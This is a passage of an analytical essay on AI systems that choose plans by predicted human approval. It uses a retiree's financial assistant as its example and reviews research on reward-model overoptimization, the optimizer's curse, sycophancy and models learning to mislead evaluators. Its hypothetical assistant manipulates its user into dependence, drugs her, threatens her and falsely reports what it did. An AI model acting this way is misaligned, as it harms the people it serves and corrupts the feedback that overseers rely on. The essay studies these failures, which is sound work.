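# Misrated plans versus correctly predicted approval from a manipulated person

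## How a system comes to choose plans by predicted approval

Some AI systems predict how much a person will approve of each option and choose the one with the highest prediction. The predictions come from an approval model, a learned function that takes a description of a plan and estimates how much a person approves of it. Designers use this method when they cannot specify the goal they have in mind but can find someone who recognises good work on seeing it. A version of this method partly shaped how chatbots such as ChatGPT respond.

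Suppose Joan, a retired teacher, gives an assistant access to her pension, savings and bills, and asks it to put her finances in order. The assistant drafts plans, such as moving a sum into bonds, paying off a loan or cancelling her second insurance policy. Its success is measured by whether Joan approves.

### Approval in place of a written goal

It is hard to write down a goal for the assistant. If it were told to maximise Joan's wealth at eighty-five, it would have her spend as little as possible until then. If it were told to keep her income steady, it would not allow for the roof that needs replacing in March. A better formula would weigh risk, tax, her wish to help a grandson and her dislike of one bank, but Joan could not state the weights. She can, however, look at two drafts and say which she prefers.

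In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described the same difficulty for robots that clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to turn "a well-scrambled egg" into a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple substitute will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) wrote more generally that people do not fully know what they want, and that optimisation enlarges small differences between what they ask for and what they want.

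Joan could in principle judge every draft herself. But reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone can sit through and rate. Designers therefore collect a modest number of judgements, fit a model to them, and use the model's predictions in place of the person's judgements.

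### Training an approval model

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the clip they preferred, said the two were equal, or declined to compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent scores.

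A comparison is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 on which the chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. If r(p) is the score of a plan p, then for any two plans p and q:

$$P(\text{Joan prefers } p \text{ to } q) = \frac{e^{r(p)}}{e^{r(p)} + e^{r(q)}}$$

Equal scores give each plan a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring plan 73 per cent, and a lead of three points gives it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices Joan made as probable as possible. It usually does this by reducing a penalty for each choice, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave plan p 73 per cent and Joan chose p, the penalty is 0.31; if she chose q, it is 1.31. Chess ratings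 similarly use the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every plan's score would not change any prediction. A high score therefore means that Joan would probably choose the plan over lower-scoring ones. It is not evidence that the plan is good by any standard outside her choices.

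The method needs little human feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although it is not at all obvious how to write a formula for a backflip.

Reward models for language models are approval models of this kind. They take a user's request and a candidate response and output a score. According to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), the raters who supplied the comparisons are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two responses to the same request. Those raters are usually a pool of hired people, whereas Joan's assistant predicts only Joan's approval.

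Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow requests, fit a reward model to human preferences they have collected, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The procedure no longer dominates as it did in early 2023, and developers now combine it with other methods, including reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. The original procedure remains the main tool for qualities that people recognise but cannot easily quantify, though Lambert cautions that the reward model's score is at best a proxy for what people want.

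### Plan search and unfamiliar plans

An approval model by itself only rates. To act, a system also needs plan search: a process that generates many candidate plans and keeps the one that the approval model rates highest. In symbols, the chosen plan is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; r(p)$$

where "arg max" means the candidate at which the score is largest. For language models the simplest version goes by the name best-of-n: the model writes n responses to one request, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the winner. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the arithmetic that makes this attractive. If one draft in ten is good, a batch of fifty contains at least one good draft 99.5 per cent of the time. Joan's assistant could exploit this by drafting fifty budgets overnight, provided that its approval model can tell which one is good.

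Reinforcement learning also pushes towards higher scores, but it does so by changing the generator step by step, so that later drafts score higher than earlier ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed that best-of-n searches close to the generator's original behaviour, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last and can move much further from it.

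A learned model's predictions are well supported only for inputs similar to its training examples, so it matters how far the search moves from those examples. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the examples the model was trained on. Suppose Joan has compared 400 pairs of plans, all involving savings accounts, index funds, insurance and an ordinary loan. A plan that transfers her house to a company abroad and rents it back to her is out-of-distribution. The approval model will still give this plan a score in the same format as any other, but Joan's recorded choices did little to determine that score.

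Search selects such plans more often than their share of the drafts would suggest. If the assistant drafts 100,000 plans, it chooses the one rated highest, while Joan has seen only 800 plans. Even if the same generator wrote all of them, the chance that any plan she saw would outscore the winner is under one per cent. With a large batch, the typical draft hardly affects the outcome. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-n as a contest between the upper extremes of two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers.

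Gao and colleagues express the distance travelled as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for ten candidates, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000, the largest batch in their experiments. It grows slowly but has no upper bound. They also note that if longer answers were always better in the training examples, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and search will then favour lengths that no rater judged. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the failure can appear suddenly, even if weak optimisation showed no problem.

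Christiano and colleagues gave an early demonstration with the Atari game Pong. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training, using a program instead of human judges to pick whichever clip earned the higher reward in the game. As the agent improved, it reached situations that those comparisons did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the aim. In some runs the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving judgements while the agent learns.

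### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 experiments, had earlier proposed basing everything an agent does on approval. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagines a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

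Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which has a target and picks whatever actions lead to it. A goal-directed assistant might have the size of Joan's estate as its target, whereas an approval-directed one predicts how Joan would rate each transfer and each letter to the bank if she had a few hours to think it over. Joan seldom has to do that thinking, because the assistant needs only the prediction.

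Christiano acknowledges that Arthur does only what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits how well Arthur can act. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, and Hugh may be a poor player. Christiano proposes strengthening the imagined Hugh with more time, computers and assistants.

Christiano also sketches a version in which Arthur learns approval from examples. Hugh rates some actions, Arthur fits a model to the ratings, and at each step Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This combines an approval model with a search over single actions. Christiano thought the approach promising but wrote that he would not want to use it when the stakes were high.

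Later work has kept the idea of rating single actions. In a 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, David Lindner described MONA, a training method that rewards each step partly for its immediate result and partly for how much sense people think it makes in the long term.

In a companion essay on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn which actions the user would prefer them to take. He called all of them act-based agents, because they focus on what the user wants done now and leave distant outcomes to the user. He made a strong claim for their safety, writing that an agent needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. He pictured a crater with the exactly right model of a person at the centre and a wide area of roughly right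 models around it. He argued that a system that lands anywhere inside will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulating them, and that these habits will move it towards the centre.

Joan's case shows why this is plausible. Even a crude model of her, with no information about the grandson or the disliked bank, would predict that she objects to anyone emptying her account or changing her passwords, and that she likes to hear about large transfers beforehand. An assistant relying on that model would be dull and would pester her with questions, but it would not ruin her. Christiano expected most errors to be this mild. He argued that if Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly and Hugh would soon notice, whereas an agent with a wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem.

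Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. As Christiano describes the objection, a model of human approval might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but with a notion of utility slightly different from theirs. It could then give its top rating to an action that kills the user. Christiano replied on Arbital that this would clearly be a bad prediction of a human, so everything depends on how hard it is for a machine to detect the error, or at least its own uncertainty. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same page, accepted this claim for actions people ordinarily take, but thought that an agent optimising over all actions would still run into unforeseen maxima.

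Carey's point seems right. Suppose an approval model correctly predicts Joan's disapproval of 9,999 out of every 10,000 ruinous plans. That amounts to much more than a vague understanding of Joan, but a search through a million ruinous plans would still find about a hundred that the model fails to reject. Whether the system chooses one of them depends on how highly the model rates it compared with the sensible plans, which experiments would have to determine.

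Christiano also regarded the wider dispute as empirical. In another exchange on Arbital, he proposed that people should reject plans with huge side effects and that agents should learn from the rejections to avoid such effects. Yudkowsky worried that a system may seem to have learned the lesson perfectly because the test problems are the same as the training problems, which is little evidence of how it would behave in unfamiliar situations where a mistake would be fatal.

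In the version that learns from examples, the timing of the judgement matters as well as the accuracy of the prediction, because Hugh may enter his rating after Arthur has acted. Christiano notes that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now, but he expected Arthur to make no effort to manipulate the ratings. If Joan judges a plan in December that began in January, her opinion may have been shaped by living with it for most of a year.

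The search can select a plan that the approval model rates highly but Joan does not approve of. It can also select a plan whose high rating is correct because the plan changes Joan into someone who approves of it.

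## The two failures defined and told apart

Joan's present approval, A_now(p), is the approval she gives plan p before it has affected her, when someone has told her accurately what it does. Her later approval, A_later(p), is the approval she gives the same plan after it has affected her. M(p) is the approval model's rating of the plan.

We can compare the three on one scale from 0 (outright rejection) to 10 (full approval). If a model was trained only on comparisons, someone must first anchor its scores to this scale, for example with a few plans that Joan has scored directly.

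### Prediction error and approval shift

Suppose the assistant is meant to serve Joan as she is on the day she hands over her accounts. The model then overrates a plan by M(p) − A_now(p), which splits into two parts:

$$M(p) - A_{\text{now}}(p) = \big[M(p) - A_{\text{later}}(p)\big] + \big[A_{\text{later}}(p) - A_{\text{now}}(p)\big]$$

The first bracket is the prediction error, which is how far the rating lies above what Joan thinks of the plan once it has run. The second is the approval shift, which is how far her opinion rose between the two judgements. The equation holds for any three numbers because later approval cancels out. It is a bookkeeping device introduced here, not a finding from the literature.

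Three plans illustrate the difference between the two failures. The honest plan pays off Joan's loan and cancels the insurance she does not need. The odd plan transfers her house to a company abroad and rents it back to her. She dislikes it when she first hears of it and just as much a year later, but the model gives it the top rating. The reshaping plan gives the assistant sole control of her money and sends her months of alarming stories about her bank and her grandson, until she trusts only the assistant. She would reject this plan in January, but by December she is glad of it, as the model predicted.

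| Plan | Present approval | Later approval | Model's rating | Prediction error | Approval shift | Total overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Reshaping | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The model rates both the odd plan and the reshaping plan 8 points above Joan's present approval of them. For the odd plan, all 8 points are prediction error, because the model was wrong about how much she would approve. For the reshaping plan, all 8 are approval shift, because the model correctly predicted her approval in December, after the plan had changed her. A plan search that uses only the ratings ranks both plans above the honest one.

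Many plans will involve both failures. Suppose a plan tries to manipulate Joan into approving of it, but her approval rises only from 1 to 2, when the model predicted 9. The prediction error is 7 and the approval shift is 1, so this counts mainly as misrating, despite the attempted manipulation. The two terms can also cancel out. If Joan's approval rises from 5 to 9 and the model predicted 5, the error of −4 offsets the shift of 4, so the model's prediction matches her present approval even though the plan changes her.

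### The same rating can be right or wrong

A model misrates a plan when its rating is far from its prediction target, the quantity its designers train it to predict. The reshaping plan's 9 is right if the target is later approval, but 8 too high if the target is present approval, for which the right answer is 1. The odd plan's 10 is off by 8 on either target.

Designers may choose the target without noticing, by deciding when to collect ratings. If Joan compares written drafts that describe the plans accurately, her answers come close to present approval. If an app asks her every December how the year's plan went, her answers are closer to later approval.

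Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the choice between present and later approval in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They describe a person at each moment by a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the person's evaluations. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well under one state and badly under another. Present approval uses the reward function of the state Joan starts in, while later approval uses that of the state the plan leaves her in.

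In one of their examples, a system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores each such action at −100 in his original state and at 100 once the system has influenced him. If the system takes this action ten times, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 using Bob's score at each step, or −1,000 using his original score throughout. Both totals represent Bob's scores accurately.

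Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly score each outcome by the user's state at that moment, because a click reflects the user as they are when they click. Fitting a reward model first and then optimising it can instead amount to scoring everything by the user's initial state. The training method can therefore determine whether the user's initial or later approval counts, even if nobody discussed that choice.

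Their other example is milder. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied. A forecast of that satisfaction would be accurate, although Alice might have found the outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

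### The later verdict and the magic button

One way to tell the two failures apart is to compare the model's prediction with the person's later verdict. If the model predicted 10 and Joan records 2, it misrated the plan. If it predicted 9 and she records 9, the prediction was right, but the plan may still have manipulated her into approving. To check, someone must have asked her beforehand to rate an accurate description of the plan. She might have given it a 7, or she might have given it a 1, which would suggest manipulation.

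Data from real conversations show both patterns, though without the earlier answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. In about 50 instances, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distortions that Claude had endorsed, and appeared to act on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 other instances, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

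Users' ratings split the same way. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs received a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Those with signs that the user had acted against their own values received a much smaller share. A model that predicted a thumbs-up for both groups would have been wrong more often about the users who regretted their actions than about those who held false beliefs.

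The sample covers only users who chose to leave a rating, and Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation in isolation. Nobody had asked the believers beforehand how they would rate an assistant that led them to such beliefs. It is reasonable to guess that they would have objected, but nobody has measured the shift in their approval.

A recorded verdict can also differ from what the person thinks. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that a system rewarded by people may manipulate or threaten them to increase its reward. It cites Marcus Hutter, who discussed this possibility for AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. If Joan enters a 9 because the assistant has threatened to freeze her pension, the model may predict the entry perfectly, but she disapproves as much as before. The comparison works only if she gives her verdict freely.

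The other test needs no data because it can be applied to a design before the system runs. It comes from *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about systems that learn their goals from people. Wireheading means getting a high reward by interfering with its source instead of doing the task. The essay imagines an AI system that must flag every 9 in a standard collection of handwritten digits. A neural network trained on past examples scores each decision from −1 for a mistake to 1 for a correct flag.

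A greedy version of this system takes whatever action scores highest now. It gains nothing by influencing people, unless the scoring network happens to reward that. Another version plans ahead and rates actions by the scoring function it expects to have later. People supply the updates to that function, and the system's actions can influence them. The essay therefore proposes a "magic button" test: the design has a problem if pressing a button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected utility for the system. This holds even though the system's only job is to flag pictures.

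To apply the same test to Joan's assistant, imagine a button that makes Joan approve of everything, including pressing the button. She would later rate pressing it 10, so if the target is her later approval and the predictions are perfect, no plan can score higher. If the target is her present approval, perfect predictions give pressing a score near 0, because Joan would be appalled if she were told accurately what the button does.

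The essay's test needs an added condition, perfect predictions, to keep the two failures apart. Her 400 comparisons of savings plans include nothing like the button, so an assistant that aims at present approval might press it because its model misrates a plan so unlike its training examples. That would be the first failure, so the test should assume zero prediction error when asking whether the assistant would press the button.

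The test shows what the objective rewards but reveals little about what the system can achieve. No real assistant has such a button, and persuading Joan takes time and may fail. A design that fails the test may therefore do her no harm if it has no effective way to change her.

### An unchanged person who is misled

A person can also approve of a bad result because the system has misled them about it, while their standards stay the same. Suppose the assistant reports that it has moved Joan's savings into an insured account, but the account is uninsured. She rates the result a 9. When her grandson shows her the paperwork, she changes her rating to a 1.

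A model that predicted the 9 forecast the record correctly, so the rating was not an ordinary prediction error. The plan had not reshaped Joan either. She wanted insured savings throughout, and she rated what the assistant had really done a 1 as soon as she learned of it. Reshaping can also work through false beliefs, so the useful check is to give the person an accurate account and ask again. Joan will withdraw her approval if she has only been misled, but she may keep to her 9 if the plan has reshaped her.

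*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the best-known experiment on misled evaluators, distinguishes three rewards. R* is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. R_human is the rating that people with limited time give. R_train is an automatic substitute for that rating, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If R_train departs from R_human, the substitute has misrated the output. In the case the paper studies, an output can score high on both R_train and R_human but low on R*.

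They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote short Python programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot responses. They rewarded the programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

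They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators saw outputs for 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Those judging answers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gave them a reason to judge accurately.

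| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

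Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved, and with the general reward model correctness fell by 1.8 points. After training, the models fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled, incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier.

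In the programming task, the automatic reward that stood in for human evaluators also predicted their judgements fairly well. Its correlation with those judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. Predicting the judgements better would not have helped much, because the evaluators were accepting wrong programs.

The experiment is now much weaker evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The code had also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

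When Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They did not rerun the human part of the study or the other two settings. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how far standard training leads models to do so.

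The original researchers defended their design in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique. They wrote that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators cannot check long documents in a limited time. That defence would be stronger if the original paper had described these choices. The experiment is still a clear example of people accepting more wrong answers while applying the same standard, but it is poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect.

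Wen and colleagues compared verdicts with an answer key, while *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings before and after buyers learned the truth about their purchase. Its 200 participants acted as shoppers with a fixed requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and rated the service again.

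One chatbot was trained on feedback given straight after each conversation. Average satisfaction with it fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once buyers knew what they had bought, and the regret rate was 64 per cent. The other chatbot was trained on feedback given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. Its ratings stayed almost level, at 3.69 and 3.71, and its regret rate was 23 per cent. The experimenters had set the shoppers' requirements, so a change in what the shoppers were looking for cannot explain the fall in satisfaction.

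### Flattery, a drug and an upsetting fact

Flattery can lead to either failure. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. Some read a reply to an imagined dispute, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Compared with people who received franker replies, those who received affirming ones rated themselves 62 per cent more in the right in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent more in the real ones. They were also 28 and 10 per cent less willing, respectively, to repair the relationship, yet they rated the quality of the replies about 9 per cent higher in both experiments.

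Whether that extra approval is a failure depends on what the same people would have said beforehand. Joan may know that she enjoys compliments and be happy for an assistant to pay them. Her present approval is then already high, and the model predicts it correctly. Byrnes, in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, argues similarly that sycophancy is not "reward hacking", the exploiting of a flawed reward, unless the average user dislikes it, and he guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. But Joan may instead want to hear when she is wrong, and months of praise may persuade her that she never is. Her higher rating is then an approval shift. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants beforehand how they would rate an assistant that took their side regardless, so nobody can say how much of the 9 per cent is an approval shift.

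A change in the user is not enough to identify flattery, because candour changes people too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with chatbots that flattered them to different degrees. The odds of lowering participants' confidence were about five times as high for an objective chatbot as for an ordinary one, though the interval around that estimate was wide. Participants were also less satisfied with the objective chatbot, at 3.76 against 4.41.

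Joan's later approval of being drugged can depend on when she is asked. Suppose a plan puts a sedative in her tea and she then approves of everything, including the sedative. Her present approval is near 0 and her later approval is 10, so a model that predicted 10 was right. But the discussion in *Reward button alignment* notes that people addicted to drugs often want to stop wanting them. Joan might rate the plan 10 in the evening and 3 the next morning, when she thinks about what she has become. A model trained on evening ratings would predict the evening rating correctly and miss the morning one by 7. Later approval therefore needs a stated time and question. A treatment that Joan chose with her doctor is different, because she approved of its effects on her before it began.

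The definition of present approval is hard to apply when a plan involves telling someone a true but upsetting fact. Suppose the assistant finds that the adviser Joan has trusted for twenty years has been overcharging her, and it plans to show her the statements and move her pension elsewhere. If someone asks her only whether to leave the adviser, she rates the plan 2. After reading the statements, she rates it 8. Carroll and colleagues define a person's cognitive state to include beliefs and emotions, so Joan's has changed. The 6-point rise looks much like one that a reshaping plan would produce.

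It disappears if we take present approval strictly. An accurate account of this plan has to mention the overcharging, and once Joan hears about that, she gives the plan 8 before the assistant has moved any money. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) draws a similar distinction between informative adverts and manipulative ones that override what a person wants. The strict reading does not help with what Joan can learn only by living through a plan, such as how it feels to manage on a smaller income. When her approval changes for that kind of reason, the size of the change doesn't show whether it discredits her later approval, so we need a separate standard to decide that. Carroll and colleagues make a related point about Bob, that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

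The shift can also go the other way. The statements might distress Joan so much that she gives the plan 3 for months afterwards, even though she would have wanted to know. If she would have given 7 to a plan that left the statements unopened, a system that targets later approval would rate staying silent above telling her.

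## When the approval model misrates an unusual plan

Even an approval model that is right on average will mislead a plan search. Every rating contains some error, and the plan with the highest rating tends to be one the model has overrated. If the batch is large and includes a few plans unlike any that Joan has judged, the top-rated plan can be one she would reject at once.

### Sparse data and scattered errors

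Joan's 400 comparisons contain little information, because each one records only which of two plans she prefers, while the plans may differ in their sums, dates, institutions, tax treatment and risks. Many scoring functions would reproduce her choices about equally well. They give similar scores to plans like those she compared, but they can give very different scores to a plan to sell her house and rent it back. Chance partly determines which of these functions training produces.

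In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much a reward model's ratings depend on the random seed used to train its underlying language model. They trained five language models that differed only in this seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then built five reward models on each, for a total of 25 per task and model size. On summaries of Reddit posts, the 25 largest reward models picked the summary that people preferred in 71.4 per cent of held-out pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models built on other language models also rated the chosen summary much lower than the model that chose it did.

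Reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar material. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) called a response unsupported if it contained a word that, by their estimate, could not come next at that point in text like their reward model's training data. They used a much stronger model in place of human judges. The reward model agreed with it on 75.9 per cent of pairs of supported responses but only 58.1 per cent of pairs of unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The share of unsupported responses rose during reinforcement learning.

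### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many attempts. In their simplest example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

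The same calculation works for a plan search. Let the prediction target be Joan's present approval, so that the error of a rating is M(p) − A_now(p). Suppose that every plan deserves the same approval and that the errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The winner is then simply the plan with the largest error. For N plans its expected error is

$$s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

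where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from it falls below x. A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. One normal draw in a hundred lies more than 2.3s above the mean, so the largest of a hundred draws should lie somewhere near there.

| Plans searched | Expected error of the winner | Winner's rating if every plan deserves 5 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
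| 100 | 2.5s | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9s | 8.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s | 9.9 |

The winner's error grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of N. At the bottom of the table, searching a hundred times as many drafts adds only about one s. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the million drafts are small variations on a hundred ideas, their errors will be similar and the winner's error will be closer to the 2.5s in the first row. If extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the winner's error will be larger than calculated.

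Testing the model's accuracy beforehand does not remove the effect. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined four common reasons for trusting a model's estimate of how well a chosen policy will do: the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data came from random assignment, the true relationship is of a kind the model can represent, and the analysts split their data between fitting and evaluation. They proved that large spurious benefits can appear even when all four hold, and also ran simulations based on matching refugees to places.

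But Joan has lost nothing so far. If every plan deserves a 5, she gets a 5 whichever one is chosen, and only the predicted 9.9 was wrong. Real plans differ in value, which reduces the disappointment. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported, in a correction to their simulation results, that expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move further apart.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for this case. Suppose that the true values and the errors are both normal and independent of each other, and that the errors average zero. The expected true value of a plan with rating m is then

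$$\text{average} + (m - \text{average}) \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If true values have a standard deviation of 2 points and errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the fraction is 4/5, so a plan rated 5 points above the average is actually about 4 points above it. Higher-rated plans are still better on average, so searching longer still helps Joan, but the plans she finds improve by less than their ratings do.

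### Why the winner can be worse than an ordinary plan

That reassurance depends on the errors having the same spread for every plan. The model rates familiar plans much more accurately than unfamiliar ones, and this difference can make a longer search harmful.

Suppose that 99 per cent of the assistant's drafts are familiar plans that deserve a 5, and the model rates them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1 per cent are unusual plans that deserve a 2, and the model rates them with a standard deviation of 2. Its ratings are unbiased for both kinds. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the same normal distribution as before.

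| Drafts | Average top rating, familiar | Average top rating, unusual | Chance that an unusual plan wins | Expected true approval of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2% | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 9.7 | nearly 100% | 2.0 |

Unusual plans make up 1 per cent of the drafts in every row, and the model does not overrate them on average. They win because the errors in their ratings are four times as widely spread as those for other plans, and a large search finds some that are rated far too high. With each row, the winning plan's rating rises and Joan's approval of it falls.

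If the assistant knew these spreads, it could easily correct the ratings by pulling each one towards the average for its kind of plan, and pulling the unreliable ones harder. Smith and Winkler recommended Bayesian corrections of this type. When all errors have the same spread, such a correction removes the bias from the estimate without changing which plan wins. When spreads differ, it can also change which plan wins. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's purpose, which might be to estimate the value of the chosen option or to minimise the loss from a wrong choice. In practice, the assistant doesn't know which ratings are unreliable.

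### Overoptimization measured against a gold model

Testing whether real reward models behave this way requires knowing the true value of thousands of responses, and human judgements at that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then searched for responses that a small model rated highly and checked how the gold model rated them. The gold model has no beliefs or moods that a response could change, so the design isolates misrating from any approval shift.

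The small model's ratings kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score relative to its starting level followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original generator, and α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. They chose this formula using batches of up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict the results for batches of up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with the logarithm of d fitted better.

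The fall matters because errors of equal spread cannot produce it. Gao and colleagues note that if selection on ordinary independent noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the rating. Their experiment does not identify the cause of the fall, but one possibility is that errors are larger on unfamiliar responses, as in the invented example.

Larger reward models reached higher peak gold scores, as did models trained on more data, but below about 2,000 comparisons models of every size did little better than chance. Joan's 400 comparisons would fall well short of that, although a model already trained on other people's choices might need fewer from her. Four times as much fresh data helped substantially, but four passes over the same data were no better than one. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold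 score peaked at almost the same distance.

Researchers don't yet know how much data a search of a given strength requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Later researchers have often taken the reward model as given, without asking how strong a search its preference data can safely support.

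### More data and corrected examples

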